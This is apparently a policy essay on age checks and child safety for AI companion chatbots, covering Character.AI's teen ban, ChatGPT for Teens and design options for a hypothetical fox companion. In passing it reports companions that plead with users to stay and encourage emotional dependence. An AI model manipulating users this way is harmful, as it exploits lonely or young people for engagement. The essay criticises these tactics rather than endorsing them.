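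### What happened at Character.AI

Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 was something of a natural test of exclusion. The change affected roughly two million of its about 20 million users. The company said it was responding to questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". A chatbot company was thus suggesting that long conversations themselves, and not just occasional terrible replies, might be a problem. But it was facing several lawsuits and questions from regulators, so the ban isn't proof that it thought the chats were harmful.

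The ban shows that an AI companion company can remove its main feature for a large group of users within a month. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy less than a year later, but it had also been fighting and settling lawsuits, and there seems to be no public data on how much the ban contributed.

It is also unclear how many teenagers got round it. Child safety advocates praised the announcement, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the planned age checks. According to Futurism, the company uses an in-house tool that analyses users' chats. A teenager who had always claimed to be 25 could presumably keep using the product until the tool flagged them.

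Ofcom concluded that age checks on British dating services seemed to have had little impact on older teenagers. It found that in December 2025 around one in ten people aged 15 to 17 spent time on dating services that had the checks. Some of these services have since added challenge ages and liveness detection. Teenagers may also move to a competitor that doesn't check ages. Almost half of the pornography services that children visited in Ofcom's research had no age checks, and if companion apps follow the same pattern, a company that does check may lose Pia this way.

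Some young people lost something they valued. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, one writer objected that many teenagers used the apps mainly for reassurance or a creative outlet when life was difficult, rather than for sex. The minor who had relied on an app to manage a mental health problem had to do without it. Another writer quit a platform after it put them in a restricted mode and asked to verify their face, because they feared that hackers might get their information or that someone might identify them.

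We can't tell from these accounts how many teenagers were worse off, because those who felt relieved to lose access may not have posted about it. But the accounts suggest that a company should treat a child it turns away at sign-up differently from one who has confided in its chatbot for five months. One user in the same study had a panic attack over an outage. If Burrow discovered Pia's age in month five and deleted the fox overnight, it would be enforcing its terms, but it might hurt her.

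The company would spend very little to give a user a shorter daily limit for a few weeks, a warning, a copy of her conversations and the name of somebody to talk to. Character.AI did some of this, starting with a limit of two hours a day and reducing it until the ban took effect.

### What happened with ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI gave likely minors a different version of ChatGPT, called ChatGPT for Teens, instead of shutting them out. It began rolling out age prediction in January 2026, seven months before launching that version. When the system isn't confident about a user's age, the company defaults to the safer experience, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

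The teenage version is supposed to be less like a friend. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said it also "shouldn't call itself a friend" (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Teenagers get more frequent reminders to take a break, and they or their parents can set quiet hours when the chatbot is unavailable.

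Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT with teen accounts that summer, so it repeated the same prompts after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts. The chatbot reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but it still talked like a friend when testers treated it like a person. It failed to refer users in crisis to help in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have, and some protections were worse than before. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no parent received an alert.

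The age prediction also did badly. Over many days of testing, it never moved accounts that testers had registered as adults to the teenage version, even after a tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The testers presumably were adults, and OpenAI's system may have picked up other signs of their real age, but that is a poor excuse for ignoring a user who says she is 13. Anthropic already looks for such statements, and reading one is much easier than guessing someone's age from the times of day they use the product.

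The Institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it can offer them something safe. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that other child safety experts were also sceptical and wanted the company to prove first that it could be trusted.

ChatGPT's age detection put some adults in the teenage version by mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* found that many were bothered more by having to hand over personal details to correct the error than by the extra step. They can keep using ChatGPT without proving their age, but with fewer features.

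### Toning down the fox

Burrow's owner could avoid most of these errors by changing the cartoon fox for everybody. That would protect the 12,000 children whom the age check missed, as well as a lonely adult who was becoming ill. Nobody would have to show a passport to talk to the fox.

How much adults would lose depends on the feature. Pleas to stay are the easiest to give up, because in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues they often made people angry, and the wellness companion Flourish never used them. Better replies to people in crisis would help users of every age. But many adults use a companion because it is affectionate, so removing all warmth from the fox to protect Pia would take away what they came for. Memory is also hard to give up, because the fox needs it to notice a problem like Pia's.

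So it makes sense to remove some features for everyone and others only for likely minors. Mistakes then matter less than they would with a ban, because an adult mistaken for a teenager gets a plainer fox until she proves her age instead of losing access entirely. The company can therefore act on weaker evidence. It might tone down the fox if there was a 30 per cent chance that a user was a child, but want to be much surer before closing the account.

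Another option is to put only the risky features behind an age check. Ofcom looked at five social media services that let people in without a check but required one for adult material. Only 2 to 5 per cent of their users completed a check in any month. The share would be much higher on Burrow if most people want the affectionate fox, but those who came for crossword help could stay anonymous.

Yu and colleagues showed eight parents and 13 developmental psychology experts real conversations that young people had had on Character.AI, then asked what they would change. Both groups preferred gently redirecting a conversation over abruptly refusing, and wanted characters to keep more emotional distance. They also suggested film-style ratings and a card disclosing each character's age, values and likely behaviour. Such a card might give parents much more information than a "13+" label.

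The parents and experts disagreed about supervision. The parents tended to see a single mention of suicide or a single flirtatious line as high risk, and wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters. The experts looked for patterns over time and would have alerted adults only in a crisis. The experts' approach seems better for a sixteen-year-old, who may stop confiding in anyone if every awkward question reaches her mother, but the parents may well be right about a nine-year-old. With so few people interviewed, the study is more useful for ideas than as evidence of what most parents want.

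### Privacy, access and free expression

The best argument against age checks is that people tell AI companions things they wouldn't tell anyone else. A man who talks to the fox about his marriage has good reason not to want his passport linked to that conversation. OpenAI says that Persona, the outside firm that checks users' ages, deletes their selfies and documents within seven days, and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. This helps, but users have to trust both companies. In October 2025 Discord, a chat app, said that a breach at an outside firm might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to appeal age decisions.

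Predicting age from chats doesn't require users to show a passport, but it does require the company to analyse what they say. The company's computers already process every message in order to answer it, but asking a question doesn't mean a user has agreed to let the company guess her age. A company could also use the same technique to guess her religion or her health. Anonymous credentials are a better solution for adults who can get them. Burrow could offer them alongside a selfie and a document check, since people who can't use one method may be able to use another.

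In *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, the American digital rights group Public Knowledge opposes broad age limits on chatbots because they could keep both children and adults from useful and expressive tools. It prefers a version for under-18s with the harmful features removed or adjusted. It also objects that the GUARD Act, the Senate bill to bar minors from AI companions, would leave companies largely free to treat adults as they like.

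That last objection seems right, and it is a good reason not to accept an age gate as a company's only precaution. The worry that teenagers would lose access is much less persuasive when Burrow's owner raises it, because the company's own terms exclude them. If the company believes the fox is good for teenagers, it can change the terms and build a version for them.

### What reasonable care might require

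Some precautions cost so little that almost any company should take them. Burrow could delete the fox's pleas for users to stay, state the age limit on the download page and act when a user says she is 12. Each time the company updates the model, an employee could pose as a suicidal teenager and check how the fox responds. None of this requires identifying users, and a two-person startup could do it in a few days.

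For a company with a million users, reasonable care probably now includes estimating ages as well. The company could give everyone the plainer fox until it was fairly confident they were adults, and let those who wanted the affectionate one sooner prove their age with a selfie or a credential. It should also measure how many children its system misses, which OpenAI hasn't done publicly. Small companies could buy age checks from an outside firm or offer only the plainer fox.

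The most expensive approach is to verify every user before the first message, pay outsiders to audit the system, and have trained staff review dangerous conversations. This would be excessive for an assistant that people mostly use for homework and recipes, because it would prevent fairly few injuries while turning away adults without documents.

Verifying every user's age is easier to justify if the adult version offers sexual role-play. When OpenAI planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, its eight wellbeing advisers unanimously warned that minors would almost certainly find a way in, according to Engadget. A 12 per cent error rate might be tolerable if the missed children got a slightly too friendly homework helper, but not if they got sexual role-play. A company that can't lower the rate and won't verify everyone should leave the feature out.
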